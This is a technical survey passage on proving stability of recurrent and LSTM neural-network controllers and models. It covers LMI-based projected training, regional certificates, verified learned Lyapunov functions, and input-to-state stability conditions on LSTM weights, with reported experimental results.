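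For example, the one-state plant $x^+ = 2x + u$ can be controlled with $u = -1.2x - 0.4\tanh x$. The transformation gives $x^+ = 0.6x - 0.2z$ with $|z| \le |x|$, so $|x^+| \le 0.8|x|$. The certificate $P = 1$, $\lambda = 0.16$ proves the same rate, $\rho = 0.8$, because the left-hand side of the condition is then $-0.12\,(x+z)^2$.

### Convex once a previous certificate is fixed

For a trained controller, the stability condition is an LMI in $P$ and the multipliers. During training, the weights are also unknown, and the condition contains products of the weights and $P$. A standard rearrangement removes these products, but the resulting matrix contains both $P$ and $P^{-1}$. If the solver takes $Q_1 = P^{-1}$ as its unknown, the matrix still contains $P = Q_1^{-1}$, which is not linear in $Q_1$.

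Gu and colleagues replace the inverse with its tangent at the previous certificate $\bar P$. For single numbers, this uses the inequality

$$\frac1q \;\ge\; 2\bar p - \bar p^2 q,$$

which holds for every positive $q$ because the difference between the two sides is $(1-\bar pq)^2/q$. They do the same for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, $\Lambda$, with inverse $Q_2$. In the matrix, $T_1 = \rho^2(2\bar P - \bar P Q_1\bar P)$ then takes the place of $\rho^2P$, while $\Lambda$ gives way to $T_2 = 2\bar\Lambda - \bar\Lambda Q_2\bar\Lambda$. The condition becomes

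$$
\begin{bmatrix} T & M^\top\\ M & Q \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} \mathcal{A} & \mathcal{B}\\ \mathcal{C} & 0 \end{bmatrix},
$$

where $T$ has the blocks $T_1$ and $T_2$ on its diagonal, $Q$ has $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and $M$ maps $(s, z)$ to $(s^+, v)$. This is linear in $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and the transformed weights together, so it describes a convex set. The tangent never exceeds the true inverse, so every solution is a genuine certificate. It also touches the inverse at the previous certificate, which means that the previous controller always satisfies the new LMI and the set never becomes empty. The price is that training has to move gradually. The block $T_1$ must be positive semidefinite, for instance, so no update can take $P$ below half of $\bar P$.

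Training then repeats three steps:

1. Change the weights by an ordinary policy-gradient step, which follows an estimate of how the reward depends on them.
2. Find the point in the convex set that is closest to the new weights and the old certificate.
3. Use the certificate found there as $\bar P$ and $\bar\Lambda$ in the next round.

The second step, the projection, requires solving a semidefinite program. The number of variables grows with the square of the network's size, and solving time usually grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the network's size can make each projection about 64 times slower. The projection runs only during training, so it doesn't slow the deployed controller.

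### Six plants and one baseline

Gu and colleagues compared their method with the same kind of recurrent network trained by policy gradient alone. The tasks were a pendulum in linear and nonlinear versions, a cart-pole, a two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint, lane keeping for a car, and frequency regulation on a model of the New England power grid. The networks had a hidden state of 16 numbers and 16 $\tanh$ units on every task except frequency regulation. The pendulum controllers received the angle but not the velocity.

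Training ran for at most 1,000 updates of 6,000 simulated steps each, and Gu and colleagues ran each method three times. On the cart-pole, the car and the grid, the projected controller reached its best reward after a single update. On the other tasks, it scored well after the first few projections and kept improving. Plain policy gradient settled at a lower reward on the cart-pole, the arm and the grid, and needed more updates on the pendulum and the car. Under its controllers, the system diverged for some starting states on every task except the car, which is stable without control.

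These results show that the constraint needn't reduce reward, but the comparison favors the constrained method. The projection uses the plant's equations, and the first $\bar P$ comes from a classical method for designing linear compensators, while the baseline had no model of the plant. Reaching the best reward in one update suggests that much of the performance came from this starting point. Five of the six plants were linear, so a linear compensator might have scored about as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

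The two pendulum tasks also used $\rho = 1$. With that value, $V$ never rises but may stay constant, so the certificate proves that the pendulum stays bounded but not that it comes to rest. The cart-pole, arm and car used $\rho = 0.98$, which guarantees convergence. The theorem covers the controller without the random variation that policy gradient adds to the commands to explore.

### The linear part has to work alone

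The limit that La Bella and colleagues proved for the global sector also applies here, so the loop must stay stable when every activation has slope zero. The linear compensator must therefore stabilise the plant by itself, though the activations can still improve the reward. In the one-state example, the controller $u = -kx - m\tanh x$ gives the loop $x^+ = (2-k)x$ at slope zero, so $k$ must lie between 1 and 3 whatever $m$ is.

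For an unstable plant, this requires commands that grow in proportion to the state. An LSTM with a linear output layer can't produce them because its output is bounded, and a real motor couldn't carry them out. If the engineer models the motor's limit as another sector-bounded function in the loop, only plants that are stable without control can pass, because the global sector of a limiter includes slope zero, the case in which no command ever reaches the plant.

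### Gates that multiply memory

A second difficulty in writing an LSTM in the standard form is that the form allows only weighted sums of memory, measurements and activation outputs. In JANET's update, $c^+ = f\odot c + (1-f)\odot\tau_c$, the gate $f$ multiplies the memory $c$ and $1-f$ multiplies the candidate $\tau_c$, and no choice of the matrices above reproduces these products.

The products can be put into the form the LMI requires by discarding most of what is known about the gate. Write $p = f\odot c$ and $r = (1-f)\odot\tau_c$, so that $c^+ = p + r$. Each gate value is between 0 and 1, so $p$ lies between 0 and $c$, and $r$ lies between 0 and the candidate's input. Both are ordinary sector conditions, which the LMI can use. But they also allow $p = c$ and $r = 0$ at every step, which keeps the memory constant, so no $V$ can decrease at every nonzero state. An upper limit on the forget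 gate would rule out constant memory but still allow $r = 0$, in which case the network does not respond to its measurements and the plant runs uncontrolled.

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) studies a different structural property of recurrent policies, but it also separates LSTMs from newer cells because an LSTM's gates depend nonlinearly on the previous hidden state. In the simplified minLSTM, the gates depend only on the current measurement. This simplification wouldn't be enough here, because the gate still multiplies the memory, and in a closed loop the measurement depends on the plant's state.

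Another option is to change the cell. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) replaces the update of a GRU, a gated network similar to an LSTM, with $-\alpha c + r\odot n$, where $r$ here is a gate and $n$ a candidate value. Apart from the new content, the memory decays at a fixed rate $\alpha$, and no gate multiplies it directly. This is meant to make two copies of the network that start with different memories converge when they receive the same inputs, which a standard GRU doesn't guarantee. Other recent work uses networks without gates. For example, *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper LMI conditions for firing-rate and Hopfield networks and uses them to design a tracking controller.

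### A larger class with an exact convex description

Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, extended the method to networks whose activations feed into each other within a single time step:

$$v = C_2c + D_4w + D_3y, \qquad w = \tanh v.$$

Now $w$ appears on both sides, so the network must solve for $w$ at every step. This is like running a feedforward network with infinitely many layers that share their weights. For activations with suitably bounded slopes, the stability certificate also guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution finds it. Setting $D_4 = 0$ gives the controller of Gu and colleagues.

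Junnarkar and colleagues also removed the need for a previous certificate when the plant is linear. They replace the weights with combinations of the weights, $P$ and the multipliers, chosen so that the stability condition is linear in the new variables. The solver finds these variables, and a formula recovers the weights. If the memory has as many numbers as the plant has states, the convex set contains every controller that passes the original sector condition. That condition is still as conservative as before, so the controller's linear part must stabilise the plant on its own.

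In the main test, the controller had to balance a nonlinear pendulum using measurements of its angle. The reward was $4 - u^2$ per step, with no term for the angle or the velocity, so little besides the constraint favored balancing the pendulum. A network with two memory numbers and four $\tanh$ units earned slightly more reward than one of Gu and colleagues' type with eight. However, the guaranteed decay was slow: with $\rho = 0.999$ and 50 steps a second, the bound takes about 14 seconds to halve.

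### Certificates for a region

When the linear part can't stabilise the loop alone, the certificate can cover only a limited region. La Bella and colleagues give two ways to construct such a certificate. In their work, the recurrent network is a model of the plant, and the controller is a linear gain applied to the network's estimated state. Their analysis assumes only a linear loop with activations in feedback, so it also applies to trained controllers like those of Gu and colleagues.

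Their first method compares $\tanh$ with a saturation, which passes inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest. An auxiliary function $\psi(v) = \operatorname{sat}(v) - \tanh v$ measures the difference, which always lies between 0 and $0.238\,v$. For the saturation itself, there is a useful regional condition. Let $e = v - \operatorname{sat}(v)$ be the part that it clips off, and let $\eta$ be any linear expression in the state whose value is between −1 and 1. Then

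$$e\,\big(\operatorname{sat}(v) + \eta\big) \ge 0,$$

because $e$ is zero for small inputs, and for larger ones $\operatorname{sat}(v)$ is $\pm1$ with the same sign as $e$. The solver can choose $\eta$ freely to enlarge the region, all within one convex program.

The second method, sector narrowing, raises the sector's lower slope from zero to $h/(1+h)$ and restricts the inputs to the range where that slope is valid. For $\tanh$, $h = 0.5$ gives a slope of $\tfrac13$ for inputs up to 2.98, and $h = 2$ gives $\tfrac23$ for inputs up to 1.29. These are local sectors like those of Yin and colleagues, but an algorithm chooses $h$. It starts near the smallest $h$ for which a certificate exists, increases $h$ in steps, and keeps the largest certified region.

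| | Auxiliary function | Sector narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | One convex program | One program for each value of $h$ |
| Finds some region | If the loop tolerates the error $\psi$ | Whenever the linearised loop is stable |
| Region in the chemical test | Larger | Smaller |
| Network states in the test | Numerical problems above 3 | Worked with up to 50 |

Both methods were tested on controlling the pH of a simulated chemical process, using a network trained on 30,000 samples. The controller included an integrator, which accumulates past errors to remove any lasting offset. The integrator ruled out a global stability certificate, so both methods could certify stability only within a region. Requiring better control performance shrank that region under both methods.

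The auxiliary function doesn't always give a larger region than sector narrowing. For the loop $x^+ = 2x - \tanh(2x)$, sector narrowing can certify every starting state within $\pm0.957$, which is the whole region of attraction. The auxiliary method must allow for an error as large as $\psi = 0.238\cdot 2x$. When $x$ is above 0.5, the next state could be as large as $2.477x - 1$, which is below $x$ only if $x$ is less than 0.677. La Bella and colleagues leave LSTM and GRU controllers to future work.

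### Learning the Lyapunov function as well

An LMI restricts the network to a form the algebra can handle. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train more general controllers and then check them with α,β-CROWN, the verifier for feedforward networks.

Their controller's memory is an estimate $\hat x$ of the plant's state. A neural observer updates it by

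$$\hat x^+ = f(\hat x, u) + \phi\big(\hat x,\ y - h(\hat x)\big) - \phi(\hat x, 0),$$

where $f$ is the plant model, $h$ predicts the measurement, and the network $\phi$ corrects the estimate when the prediction is wrong. If the estimate is exact, the last two terms cancel and it stays exact. The controller receives both the estimate and the measurement, and a limiter keeps its command in the allowed range. The closed-loop state $s$ combines the plant's state with the estimation error, so it has twice as many entries as the plant's state.

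Training adjusts the controller, the observer and $V$ together. Gradient ascent searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, and training then reduces the violations at all the states found so far. The search takes little compute because it does not have to prove that the condition holds. Other terms in the training objective enlarge the region, improve the observer's one-step predictions and keep the weights small, which makes verification easier.

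The proof comes after training. For a box $\mathcal{B}$ and a level $L$, the verifier checks that every $s$ in $\mathcal{B}$ satisfies

$$\Big(V(s^+) \le (1-\kappa)V(s)\ \text{ and }\ s^+ \in \mathcal{B}\Big)\quad\text{or}\quad V(s) \ge L,$$

where $\kappa$ is now a small positive constant. States in the box with $V < L$ then stay there and converge to the target. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box and then certified only the largest level set that fitted inside. For the two-dimensional loop $x^+ = 0.9x$ with $V = \|x\|^2$ and a square box, they certify only the inscribed disc, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

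Yang and colleagues verified a pendulum controller in 94 seconds. The controller received only the pendulum's angle, and the motor could supply only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Verifying a controller for a drone that moved in a vertical plane, with six distance readings from a laser sensor, took 8.9 hours. The drone system's closed-loop state had eight entries, and the box allowed heights within 0.1 metres of the target.

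The condition covers one step and doesn't depend on the form of the memory. Since α,β-CROWN can handle products of gates, it could in principle check an LSTM in the same way. But Shen's loop with ten JANET cells has twelve dimensions, and halving every side of a twelve-dimensional box once creates 4,096 smaller boxes, compared with 256 in eight dimensions.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extends the combination of counterexamples and α,β-CROWN to continuous time. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses networks that are positive away from the target by construction, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. The method can also enlarge the certified region without retraining.

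### Sampling first, proving second

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, train observers to estimate both a plant's state and the unknown disturbance acting on it. The first stage of training penalises every sampled estimation error at which $V$ fails to fall fast enough. The second stage penalises the largest eigenvalue of the LMI's matrix until it is negative, which proves stability for all errors under the LMI's assumptions.

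The first stage alone proves the condition only near the samples, so the certificate comes from the second stage. If the condition holds with a margin at one sample, and the network's output can't change too fast, the condition also holds in a ball around that sample. With enough successful samples, the balls probably cover the whole chosen domain. However, the number of balls needed can grow exponentially with the dimension, and the theorem applies only if training has already succeeded at the samples.

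Tests on a model of the X-29 aircraft show why the warm start helps. A direct LMI solver worked for an observer with 9 neurons but not for one with 128. The table compares three ways to train an observer with 576 neurons.

| Training | Time (seconds) | Estimation error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 100 | 1.03 |
| LMI penalty only | 2,210 | 0.27 |
| Samples, then LMI penalty | 895 | 0.22 |

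Wang and colleagues describe how to extend the method to Gu and colleagues' recurrent controllers, but leave experiments with controllers to future work. The first of two stages would sample closed-loop states and add a penalty wherever $V(s^+)$ exceeds $\rho^2V(s)$ minus a margin. The second would apply Gu and colleagues' projection, starting from the pre-trained weights. The first stage could also train an LSTM, because it only evaluates the loop at sampled states, but the second requires the standard form without products.

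### When the model is wrong

All of these proofs rely on a model of the plant. Gu and colleagues can account for model error by treating the difference between the model and the plant as an unknown component that satisfies an integral quadratic constraint. The certificate then covers every plant whose error meets the constraint. They handle the nonlinear pendulum this way, using the fact that $\theta - \sin\theta$ lies between 0 and $0.41\,\theta$ for angles up to 1.4 radians. This bound fails at larger angles, so a complete proof must also show that the pendulum stays within that range. Junnarkar and colleagues instead bound the slope of $\theta - \sin\theta$ between 0 and 2, which holds at every angle.

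| Method | During training | After training | Under model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected recurrent controllers | Every projected controller has a certificate | Convergence from every start if $\rho < 1$ | Covered within a bound set beforehand |
| Recurrent equilibrium controllers | Every projected controller has a certificate | Convergence from every start | Covered if the error is sector-bounded |
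| Regional conditions | The solver designs the gain, with no training | Convergence from an ellipsoid | No explicit bound on errors in the plant model |
| Learned $V$ with neural observer | No proof, only a search for violations | Convergence from the verified region | Not covered, except for an unknown initial state |
| Two-stage observer | No global proof until the LMI holds | Small estimation error | Covers disturbances with a bounded rate of change |

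A certificate for a learned model can still be useful in practice. Junnarkar and colleagues trained a network to imitate a pendulum, then trained a controller with a stability certificate for that network. The certificate didn't apply to the pendulum itself, but the controller brought the pendulum upright from all 49 starting states tested. They had also added a reward for stability on the true pendulum, so this result can't be attributed to the certificate alone.

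A certificate can fail when model errors are larger. Wang and colleagues randomly changed the X-29's dynamics and sensor matrices by half their size. The aircraft then stayed within the allowed distance of its target in 56 of 100 trials with the largest neural observer and in 49 with a linear one, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the successful trials, the average tracking error was 0.012 metres with the neural observer and 0.205 metres with the linear one.

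## Stability conditions on the LSTM cell itself

The training methods with built-in certificates exclude gates that multiply memory. Other work keeps the full LSTM but proves a weaker result, the stability of the network without the plant. It treats the measurements as arbitrary bounded inputs and derives stability from the size of the network's weights. The check requires only a few matrix norms and one inequality, without unrolling or a semidefinite program.

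### What input-to-state stability adds

Write $\chi = (c, h)$ for the LSTM's own state. The network is input-to-state stable (ISS) if at every time $t$

$$\|\chi(t)\| \le \beta\big(\|\chi(0)\|,\, t\big) + \gamma\big(\text{largest input so far}\big) + \gamma_b\big(\|b_c\|\big),$$

where $\beta$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, and $\gamma$ and $\gamma_b$ are zero at zero and increase from there. In words, the initial memory fades, and what remains is limited by the size of the inputs and of the candidate's offset $b_c$. The incremental form introduced earlier, $\delta$ISS for short, bounds the distance between two copies of the network in the same way.

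Boundedness alone would say little about an LSTM, whose hidden state always lies between −1 and 1. The stronger requirement is that the memory must fade to zero when the inputs and $b_c$ are zero. Take one cell whose gates all stay at one half:

$$c^+ = \tfrac12 c + \tfrac12\tanh(4h), \qquad h = \tfrac12\tanh c.$$

This cell settles at about $0.89$ or $-0.89$, depending on the sign of its starting value, and stays there. It stores one bit forever, so it isn't ISS even though its state stays bounded. Bakker's cart-and-pole task called for this kind of storage because the network could observe the mode only in the first second. A $\delta$ISS network would instead have to keep inferring the mode from how the cart responds.

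### One inequality on the weights

*Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest condition. Let $|c|$ be the largest absolute value among the entries of $c$, and let $\|U\|$ be the largest sum of absolute values along any row of $U$. Since the measurements are bounded and every entry of $h$ lies between −1 and 1, the forget gate's input has an upper bound that we can compute from $W_f$, $U_f$ and $b_f$. Applying $\sigma$ to that bound gives an upper bound $\bar f$ on the forget gate's value. We compute the bounds $\bar\imath$ and $\bar o$ for the input and output gates the same way.

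Because $\tanh z$ is never further from zero than $z$, the LSTM's update gives

$$|c^+| \le \bar f\,|c| + \bar\imath\,\big(\|U_c\|\,|h| + \|W_c\|\,|y| + |b_c|\big), \qquad |h^+| \le |c^+|.$$

Now let $M$ be the larger of $|c|$ and $|h|$. Both can be at most $M$ before the step, so

$$M^+ \le r M + \bar\imath\,\big(\|W_c\|\,|y| + |b_c|\big), \qquad r = \bar f + \bar\imath\,\|U_c\|.$$

If $r < 1$, the effect of the initial memory shrinks by at least a factor of $r$ per step, and the inputs and offset together contribute at most $\bar\imath(\|W_c\|y_{\max} + |b_c|)/(1-r)$. This is the definition of ISS, so the condition is

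$$\bar f + \bar\imath\,\|U_c\| < 1.$$

For stacked LSTM layers, it is enough that each layer satisfies the inequality, because every layer passes on a hidden state between −1 and 1.

### Long memory makes the proof harder

If no gate's input exceeds 1, then $\bar f = \bar\imath = \sigma(1) = 0.731$, and the condition allows $\|U_c\|$ up to $0.269/0.731 = 0.37$. If the forget gate's input can reach 3, $\bar f$ rises to 0.953 and the limit on $\|U_c\|$ falls to 0.065. The table keeps the input gate's bound at 1 and varies the forget gate's. The half-life is the number of steps a cell takes to lose half its content if the forget gate stays at its largest value and nothing new comes in.

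| Largest forget-gate input | $\bar f$ | Half-life (steps) | Limit on $\lVert U_c\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 5.5 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 14 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 103 | 0.009 |
| 6.6 | 0.9987 | 530 | 0.002 |

The last row uses the forget value that van der Westhuizen and Lasenby chose for long sequences. An LSTM that meets the condition at this value has recurrent candidate weights close to zero, so its cells mostly accumulate measurements separately and influence each other only through the gates.

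Half-lives are measured in steps, so their length in seconds depends on the sampling rate. Fourteen steps last 140 seconds for a chemical reactor sampled every 10 seconds, but only 0.07 seconds for a brake sampled 200 times a second.

The condition is harder to satisfy in wide networks because each row of $U_c$ has more entries. A common initialisation draws every weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ cells. The absolute values in a row then sum to about $\sqrt n/2$, or 5.7 for 128 cells, which is fifteen times the limit in the table's first row. Training has to make the weights much smaller before the proof applies.

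Part of the trade comes from the LSTM's separate gates. The proof has to assume that the forget gate and the input gate are both at their largest at once. JANET rules that out by using $1-f$ as its input gate, and the same derivation gives

$$|c^+| \le \big(1 - (1-\bar f)(1-\|U_c\|)\big)\,|c| + \text{a term for the inputs and offset}.$$

JANET is therefore ISS whenever $\|U_c\| < 1$, however long its memory. For δISS, longer memory again requires a tighter bound on the recurrent weights, because two copies of the cell can have different gate values. A similar calculation gives the condition $\tfrac12\|U_f\| < (1-\bar f)(1-\|U_c\|)$. With $\bar f = 0.9987$ and $\|U_c\| = 0.5$, $\|U_f\|$ must be below 0.0013, so the gate can barely depend on the memory.

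How much this reduces performance depends on the task. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) gives earlier stability conditions for LSTMs, with a projection that enforces them during training, and reports that stable models often performed about as well as unstable ones on sequence benchmarks. It also proves that a feedforward network with a fixed window of recent inputs can approximate a stable recurrent network. For example, if differences in memory shrink by 5% per step, they are a thousand times smaller after 135 steps, so the last 135 inputs determine the current memory almost completely.

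*Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) studies a different kind of stability, in which a small change to the weights causes only a small error. Targets with exponentially fading memory can be approximated in this stable way. Targets whose memory fades more slowly are harder to approximate stably. For a target with polynomially fading memory, larger networks tolerated only smaller changes to their weights.

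### The first condition and a probabilistic safety check

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, proved ISS with an explicit Lyapunov function, the sum of the absolute values of all entries of $c$ and $h$. Since $h^+$ is at most $\bar o$ times as large as $c^+$, this sum is at most $1+\bar o$ times the size of $c^+$. The resulting conditions are

$$(1+\bar o)\,\bar f < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1+\bar o)\,\bar\imath\,\|U_c\|_1 < 1,$$

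where $\|U_c\|_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute values. The way the bounds are computed makes $\bar o$ at least one half, so $\bar f$ must be below two thirds. Such a cell loses half its content in less than two steps.

Bonassi and colleagues trained a five-cell network under these constraints to model a simulated reactor that neutralises acid. It reproduced the pH in validation data with a fit of 98%, where 100% means no error. They then wanted to know how far the model's output could stray. ISS gives an explicit bound, but they expected it to be too loose and used random sampling instead. Their method draws $N$ random initial states and input sequences, runs the network on each, and takes the largest output. With

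$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta + 1\Big)$$

samples, the probability that a new run exceeds that output is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$. (This $\beta$ is a number, not the fading term in the definition of ISS.) For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, this means 2,964 runs.

The network's outputs stayed in almost the same range as the reactor's. The result covers runs of 2,000 steps drawn from one chosen distribution, and up to one run in a hundred may break the bound. A controller that reacts to the plant could produce input sequences that the distribution rarely generates.

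### Comparing two copies, and using the model for control

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, relaxed the limit on the forget gate by tracking the sizes of $c$ and $h$ separately. Their ISS condition is

$$\bar f + \bar o\,\bar\imath\,\|U_c\|_2 < 1,$$

where $\|U_c\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $U_c$ can stretch a vector's ordinary length. De Carli and colleagues present the absence of $\bar o$ from their own condition as an advantage, because training then has fewer parameters to constrain. But $\bar o$ is below 1, so leaving it out makes the condition stricter for a single cell, where the two norms agree. In the cell with half-open gates, a stored bit is possible exactly when the recurrent weight exceeds 2. Terzi and colleagues' inequality gives that threshold, while De Carli and colleagues' stops at 1.

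With more cells, either condition can hold when the other fails. Suppose four cells all receive input from the first cell with weight 0.3 and no gate input exceeds 1. The largest row sum is 0.3, so the row-sum condition holds, but $\|U_c\|_2$ is 0.6, so the 2-norm condition fails. The advantages of both conditions can also be combined. After one step $|h| \le \bar o\,|c|$, and substituting this into the derivation above gives the condition $\bar f + \bar o\,\bar\imath\,\|U_c\| < 1$, where $\|U_c\|$ is the largest row sum.

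For $\delta$ISS, let $\Delta c$ and $\Delta h$ be the differences between two copies. The logistic function's slope is at most $\tfrac14$, so for equal inputs

$$
\begin{aligned}
\|\Delta c^+\| &\le \bar f\,\|\Delta c\| + \alpha\,\|\Delta h\|,\\
\|\Delta h^+\| &\le \bar o\,\|\Delta c^+\| + \tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\,\|U_o\|_2\,\|\Delta h\|,\\
\alpha &= \tfrac14\bar c\,\|U_f\|_2 + \bar\imath\,\|U_c\|_2 + \tfrac14\bar g\,\|U_i\|_2.
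\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\bar g$ is the largest candidate value and $\bar c = \bar\imath\,\bar g/(1-\bar f)$ is the largest cell value, provided the cells start below it. These two inequalities define a 2-by-2 matrix, and the network is $\delta$ISS if that matrix's spectral radius, the largest modulus of its eigenvalues, is below 1. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Schimperna and Magni, 2023) shows that the matrix also yields a Lyapunov function for the distance between two copies of the network. The matrix stays 2-by-2 however many cells the network has, whereas Shen's sum-of-squares programs grow with every cell.

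Terzi and colleagues used the LSTM as the plant model in a predictive controller. At each step, the controller simulates the model some steps ahead, chooses the commands with the best predicted outcome and applies only the first. The simulation has to start from the right memory, so an observer runs a copy of the LSTM and corrects its gates whenever the measured output differs from the predicted one. If the plant matches the model, the observer's estimate converges even without corrections, because the influence of the initial memory fades in a $\delta$ISS network.

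The test again used the simulated pH reactor, with a seven-cell network trained under a penalty for violating the $\delta$ISS condition. The network achieved a fit of 96.5% and satisfied the condition with a spectral radius of 0.95. The 2019 condition would have rejected its forget-gate bound of 0.82. The recurrent weights had norm 0.4 in the candidate but only 0.01 in each gate, so the gates responded almost entirely to the current input and made little use of feedback from memory.

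The controller moved the reactor through five pH targets while respecting the limits on its valve. Terzi and colleagues proved that the loop is stable, but their proof assumes that the plant behaves exactly like the LSTM. The simulated reactor did not match the LSTM exactly, and near pH 8 the observer's estimate kept a constant error.

Schimperna and Magni add an estimated disturbance to the model to remove such errors and tighten the output limits to allow for mistakes in the estimate. Their stability proof assumes that the plant equals the LSTM plus a disturbance that settles to a constant. For the real plant, they prove that the steady-state error is zero if the loop converges, but they do not prove that the loop converges.

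### Deeper networks and measured data

*Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues, 2023) extends the $\delta$ISS result to stacked layers. Each layer affects only itself and later layers, so the matrix for the whole network is block-triangular, and it is stable if each layer's own 2-by-2 matrix is stable.

They modelled a real electronic brake, predicting the pressure at the master cylinder and at the caliper from the position of a piston. An LSTM with two layers of eight cells reached a fit of 88.6% and satisfied the stability condition with some margin. A linear model had larger steady-state errors and sometimes predicted negative pressures. The paper doesn't include an LSTM trained without the constraint, so it doesn't show how the constraint affected accuracy.

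De Carli and colleagues did make that comparison, on an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. Their three-layer LSTM predicted twelve temperatures from seven inputs sampled every 30 seconds. Training added a penalty for violating the ISS condition and saved only weights that met it. The constrained LSTM had a higher median fit than the same network trained without the penalty, which violated the condition. But they had tuned the layer sizes and learning rate for the constrained version, and the test set was a single experiment. The oven is also stable by itself, so the constraint built a correct assumption about it into the network.

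Similar proofs exist for simpler cells. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) covers a gated cell with fewer weights, and *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) covers another, whose hidden state can reach 2 instead of 1.

### Shrinking the invariant set

The bounds on the gates assume only that $h$ lies between −1 and 1, but $h$ never exceeds $\bar o\tanh\bar c$ in magnitude, which is less than 1. Yoshihara and colleagues substitute this smaller limit into the gate formulas, get a smaller $\bar c$, and repeat. Each round gives an invariant set inside the previous one. The guarantee then requires the network to start in the smaller set, which it does if its memory starts at zero.

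An example is a single cell with no biases and all recurrent weights equal to 0.33, where the measurement contributes at most 0.5 to the input of each gate and of the candidate.

| Round | Assumed limit on $\lvert h\rvert$ | $\bar f$ | $\bar c$ | New limit on $\lvert h\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.696 | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.670 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Final values | 0.55 | 0.664 | 1.17 | 0.55 |

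The proof fails with the values in the first row, which give a spectral radius of 1.01, but the same network passes with those in the last row, which give 0.92.

Yoshihara and colleagues also bound a gate more tightly when its offset is negative. The older formulas use absolute values, so an offset of −2, which makes a gate forget quickly, counts the same as +2. If the other terms add up to at most 1, the true maximum of that gate is $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. The older formulas give a bound of 0.95, while Yoshihara and colleagues get 0.5.

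In a test with 20 randomly generated one-cell networks, 20 rounds of refinement lowered the spectral radius by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then satisfied the condition. On a 22-cell model of two connected water tanks, refinement improved the estimates much less.

### How long recovery takes

Suppose a sensor gives bad readings for a while and then works normally again. Yoshihara and colleagues define the recovery time as the time from the end of the fault until the output stays within $e$ of what it would have been without it. Once the readings are normal, the disturbed network and an undisturbed copy receive the same inputs and differ only in memory. Their distance is at most the diameter $D$ of the invariant set, so for a single layer recovery is complete once

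$$\|U_y\|\,\mu\,\lambda^t D \le e,$$

where $\lambda$ is the spectral radius, $U_y$ holds the output weights, and $\mu$ is a factor computed from the 2-by-2 matrix. Everything in this bound comes from the weights, so it holds for any fault within the allowed input range. Leaving $\mu$ aside, a hundredfold reduction takes 90 steps at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 21 at $\lambda = 0.8$.

A penalty during training pushes $\lambda$ below a chosen value. For the water tanks, stronger penalties shortened the recovery time but increased the prediction error. Yoshihara and colleagues also compared the penalty with adding random pulses to the training data. The test fault raised both level readings by 1 or 9 units for about ten steps, on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper reports recovery times without a unit, so only their ratios are informative.

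| | Ordinary training | Strong pulses in the data | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction error | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Recovery time, fault of 1 | 21.3 | 4.5 | 0.86 |
| Recovery time, fault of 9 | 24.4 | 4.9 | 1.04 |
| Largest deviation, fault of 1 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Largest deviation, fault of 9 | 1.23 | 5.88 | 2.80 |
| Spectral radius | $1.5\times10^{11}$ | $1.3\times10^{6}$ | 0.95 |
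| Guaranteed recovery time | none | none | 19.3 |

With the penalty, the network recovered about 25 times faster than with ordinary training, but it also reacted more strongly while the fault lasted. $\delta$ISS limits that reaction through $\gamma$, which the penalty doesn't target. The guaranteed recovery time is about 20 times longer than the observed times.

The ordinary network recovered even though its spectral radius was above $10^{11}$. The formula for $\bar c$ probably explains the large radius. If the weights allow a forget-gate input of 25, then $1-\bar f$ is about $10^{-11}$ and $\bar c$ can be as large as $7\times10^{10}$, even if no real input sequence brings the cell state near that value. Failing the condition is therefore very weak evidence about how a network behaves. Yoshihara and colleagues expect both the loose estimates and the loss of accuracy to get worse on tasks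 that need longer memory.

### A stable cell in an unstable loop

An LSTM whose weights are all zero passes every test above. Its memory halves at each step and its command is always zero. When it controls the double integrator, a mass with a velocity of 0.01 drifts 10 units in 1,000 steps. The cell's certificate is valid, but it assumes bounded measurements, and this loop doesn't keep them bounded.

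The controller doesn't need to be stable either. The integrator in La Bella and colleagues' pH controller isn't ISS, because a constant error makes its output grow without limit, yet the loop had a regional certificate.

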